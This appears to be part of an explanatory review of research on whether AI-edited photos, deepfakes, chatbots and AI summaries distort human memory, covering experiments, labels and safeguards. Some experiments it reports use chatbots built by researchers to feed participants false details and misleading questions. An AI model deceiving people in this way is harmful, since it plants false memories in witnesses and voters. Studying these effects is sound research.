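As of December 2026, there appears to be no published direct replication of the experiment, no reanalysis of its data and no formal critique. Press coverage in October 2026 described the same experiment, though it could give the impression of new evidence. The coverage followed a Washington Post interview with Pattie Maes, the paper's senior author. Yildirim (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say*, retold the experiment from that interview, and IT之家 described the same 24 photographs and 200 participants. Leong (2026), in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*, called the study "recent",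 though the experiment was by then at least two years old. Leong also wrote of people remembering "events that never actually took place", but the experiment had asked about details such as a bride's smile.

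## Could AI-made pictures and videos be used to manipulate people through memory?

Misremembering a stranger's smile does no harm, but much of the discussion in the 2025 paper is about details that would matter at a trial or before an election. According to IT之家, Pattie Maes told the Washington Post that she considers all of this very dangerous. Her team's experiment tested only the first step towards such harms, but other experiments are relevant to some of the later steps.

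### What the researchers expect

As an example from the courts, Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite the case of Steve Titus, who was wrongly convicted of rape in 1980. The victim wasn't very confident when she picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had become more confident by the trial, after suggestive identification procedures and extra information from the police. New evidence later cleared Titus, but the case had ruined him, and he died at 35, just before a court was due to hear his lawsuit against the police.

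The researchers fear that AI-made posts about a crime could do the same to witnesses on a much larger scale. They write that, "as our study has shown," false stories on social media could inflate the confidence of a witness who had little to begin with. The study didn't show this, because nobody in it witnessed a crime and the researchers measured confidence only once, at the end, so they couldn't see it rise. The Titus case shows how much damage a mistaken witness can do, but it didn't involve a doctored picture.

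The paper's political examples involve longer chains of events. For example, someone attends a rally, later sees an edited picture with a bigger crowd, and comes to remember the crowd as bigger. They conclude that the candidate is popular and move towards what looks like the majority view. The experiment tested something like the first step, in which an edited picture changes a memory. But its participants had looked at a picture for five seconds, and a person who spent an afternoon in a crowd has far more to remember.

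Pataranutaporn and colleagues also worry that editing software trained on biased data could keep altering pictures to fit stereotypes, and that people would then remember the altered scenes as fact. One of their edits changed a runner's ethnicity, but they didn't measure whether any edit changed what participants thought of a group.

The researchers also hope the technology can help people. A therapist could show a patient a series of pictures of a traumatic event, each slightly less distressing than the last. Someone nervous about public speaking could look at a photograph of an old speech in which AI has improved their posture. The researchers want professionals to supervise the therapy and people to know about the editing. They tested neither use, and neither clearly needs a false memory. A patient could become calmer about an event while still remembering it accurately. But if these uses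 do depend on false memories, the memories have to persist even when people know about the editing, and in that case disclosure wouldn't protect people from a manipulator either.

### Does video mislead people more than text?

A manipulator who wants voters to think badly of a politician can write a false story, so a fake video is worth the extra trouble only if it works better.

Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, had a first-year undergraduate make political deepfakes quickly, using tools that anyone can find online. They compared the videos with misinformation in text and in synthetic audio, in an experiment with 443 people. The Journal's *People who watched deepfakes of Irish politicians formed false memories* describes how it worked. Participants went through a series of news stories and said where they had seen them before. Mixed in with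 the real stories was a fake in which Simon Harris, Micheál Martin or Mary Lou McDonald said something damaging about housing. People "remembered" the fake story about 23% of the time when they saw it as a video and about 22% of the time when they read it. (The Journal puts the number of participants at more than 2,000, so these percentages may not come from exactly the same data as the paper's 443.)

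The fakes also changed how people said they would vote. Murphy and colleagues report that deepfakes cut voting intention by up to 20%, but The Journal gives overall falls of 4% for video and 13% for text. Since the two formats produced false memories at almost the same rate, memory can't explain why text had the larger effect. Voters can turn against a politician because they believe a story, whether or not they think they remember it. So the fall is good evidence that fake stories persuade people, but weak evidence that they do so through memory.

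Earlier work had suggested the same thing. *Deepfake false memories* (2022) reports two experiments in which 682 people saw fake news stories as text alone, with a photograph, or with a deepfake video. Some of those who saw the videos reported false memories, but the videos didn't consistently produce more than the other formats. In *Face/Off* (2023), Murphy, Ching and colleagues showed 436 people clips from film remakes that don't exist, such as *The Matrix* with Will Smith as Neo. The average false memory rate was 49%, and many people remembered the remake as better than the original. Short written descriptions produced false memories just as effectively. Lero, the Irish research centre where some of the team work, describes the 49% as people who believed the remake was real, which is a looser standard than remembering it.

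These results don't conflict with the doubling of errors in the 2025 image study, because the two comparisons were different. The control group in the image study saw the unedited images again, while the comparison group in the Irish experiments got the same false information in another format. A fake video can therefore distort memory much more than accurate material does, but no more than a written version of the same falsehood. To test whether pictures distort memory more than text does, the image study would have needed another group that read a misleading caption, such as one that mentioned the bride's smile, instead of seeing an altered picture.

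The two lines of research also tested memory for different things. People in the image study had seen the original and misremembered part of it, whereas a "false memory" in the Irish experiments meant claiming to have come across an invented story before. A transcript loses little of what a politician says about housing, but a picture might change how people remember the look of a face or a street more than a sentence would. Loftus and her colleagues' reasoning about the shovel suggests this, but the image study can't settle it without its caption group.

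*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of deepfakes and found no clear evidence that they are uniquely persuasive. Many of the studies didn't compare deepfakes with text or other kinds of misinformation. The review notes that the hot-air balloon experiment also lacked such a comparison, and cites later work in which photographs produced no more false memories than written narratives. This may be because a narrative makes people think harder about the false event. But the review also cites a study in which doctored photographs with text were more credible than text alone. Credibility might help a false story spread even if it doesn't make the story easier to "remember".

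So video probably helps a manipulator less than most people would guess. This is only mildly reassuring, because it also means manipulation can work without video.

### Conversations, and errors that last

If AI gives manipulators an advantage over a written lie, it so far seems more likely to come from conversation than from pictures or videos. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus and Maes (2024), imitated a police interview. They showed 200 people a video of a crime, then had them answer questions in a survey, with a scripted chatbot, or with a chatbot that generated its own replies. Five of the questions were misleading; the researchers give the example of asking a witness who saw a knife about a gun. There was also a control group.

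The generative chatbot produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. The comparison with the survey is a fairer measure of what the chatbot added, because a misleading question can plant a false detail without any AI. MIT Media Lab concludes from this and the team's other experiments that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity" to distort memory. That goes too far, because the interview experiment didn't compare the chatbot with a human interviewer, and human interviewers have a long record of misleading witnesses.

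The researchers tested people again a week later. The number of false memories from the generative chatbot had stayed the same, and people's confidence in them was still higher than in the control group. The image study had no follow-up, and most of the deepfake studies in Ching and colleagues' review took measurements immediately. False memories from pictures may well last too. The doctored footage in the 2009 experiment still had an effect after two weeks, although people in that experiment had performed the actions themselves.

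The researchers who ran the image study also ran a 2025 experiment in which 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, while others discussed it with an honest chatbot or with one that slipped in false details. The misleading chatbot produced significantly more false memories than the other conditions. The misleading summary produced slightly more than the honest versions, but PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* reports that this difference could have been chance. People who talked to the misleading chatbot also had the lowest confidence in what they remembered. The image study found the opposite effect on confidence, so AI doesn't always make people surer of their mistakes. Making witnesses doubt their memories may also be useful to a manipulator.

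A correction may still undo a false memory that lasts a week when nobody challenges it. In a follow-up with 300 people, Murphy and colleagues found that once participants were told the political stories were fake, the stories had no lasting measurable effect on their beliefs or memories. Voters rarely get such a clear correction, which named the exact false story and came from the people who had made it up.

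### Do labels and warnings protect people?

Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that labels aren't enough, because false memories increased even though every altered picture carried an AI label. But the control group's unaltered pictures carried the label too, so there was no unlabelled group to show whether, or how much, the labels helped. The label also said only that AI had "enhanced" the picture, not that any detail might be false.

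Sim, Eiger and Kohno's *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026) provides a better test, though with text instead of pictures. Participants watched an animated clip in which a car approached a stop sign or a yield sign and then hit a pedestrian. One or two days later, they read a summary of the clip and took a memory test. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), among the 331 participants, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

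The researchers told some participants that AI had written the summary and others that a person had. What they were told made no difference to how many accepted the false detail, and neither did their trust in AI or familiarity with it. This shows that naming AI as the author gives no protection by itself, at least for this one detail. The result is weaker evidence about warnings, because nobody told participants to expect a mistake, and people who hear that a summary comes from AI may assume it is as reliable as a human one.

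Making people more sceptical may not be the answer either, and a label telling people to distrust AI does little for those who already do. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants judged AI summaries less useful than user reviews and said they would side with the reviews if the two disagreed. Yet the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as more influential. The study tested judgments, not memories, but its results fit those of the image study, which did not find that sceptical people made significantly fewer errors.

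Active checking looks more promising. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later they read an AI-generated police report, which contained errors in some people's versions. The errors damaged people's memory of the incident and changed how they saw it, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Two safeguards largely reduced the damage: having people look for errors as they read, and showing them footage from an officer's body camera. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection more cautiously, as "partial".

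This supports one of the remedies proposed in the image study, labels that make people stop and think about whether a picture is accurate. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also want software that detects altered media, rules that make political campaigns disclose their use of AI, better media literacy, and training for judges, lawyers and police. These could keep some fakes away from witnesses and voters, but the experiment tested none of them. General suspicion also has a drawback. Ching and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, in which the most common deepfake-related misinformation was the claim that real footage was fake.

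Lawmakers have so far relied mostly on disclosure. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act set August 2026 as the date its requirement to disclose deepfakes would take effect. Viewers can't learn from such a label which detail is false.

### Distortion without a manipulator

AI can also misreport an event when nobody intends to deceive. Sim, Eiger and Kohno asked ChatGPT and Gemini for neutral, factual summaries of the accident clips. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and all 20 contained mistakes. The sample was small, with two short clips and one prompt. For the memory experiment, the researchers edited the summaries to name the wrong sign, so it remains unknown whether a summary that leaves out the collision would make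 people forget it.

The same problem could affect tools meant to help people remember. IT之家 describes two systems from Maes's group, Memoro and MemPal, which record parts of a person's day so that the person can later ask what someone said or where they left their keys. Maes has a personal reason for this work, since her mother began to forget who had visited the day before. People with failing memories have the most to gain from such tools but would also find it hardest to notice a wrong answer.

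People often alter photographs themselves. Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *I'm happy even though it's not real*, asked 12 people in Australia to bring photographs from about one, five and ten years earlier and edit them with AI. Among other things, the researchers asked participants whether they wanted to change a picture to reflect how they had felt or to match their memory better. Participants cared more about whether a picture felt right than whether it was accurate. They changed surroundings freely but treated faces as off limits, because changing a face affected the person's identity.

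That instinct may not protect their memories. In the image study's videos, edits to surroundings caused almost as many extra errors as edits to people, so there is no reason to think that making the sky sunnier is safe.

Wu and colleagues didn't test anyone's memory. They argue that sorting memories into true and false doesn't help explain why people edit their own pictures. This seems right for a holiday album. Someone who brightens a grey beach may be recording how happy they were, and choosing the edit made participants think about the day again, which could strengthen a memory as easily as distort it. But Wu and colleagues also see a risk that edits will lose information and gradually change what people recall. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people eventually forget which edits they made, after which their own pictures would mislead them much as pictures edited by a stranger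 would. They recommend testing this but haven't done so.

When a phone edits a picture automatically, its owner may never have known about the change in the first place. Looking for errors won't help much if the edited version looks ordinary. The unedited photograph, if the phone has kept it, would be the closest equivalent to the body-camera footage in Spearing's experiment.
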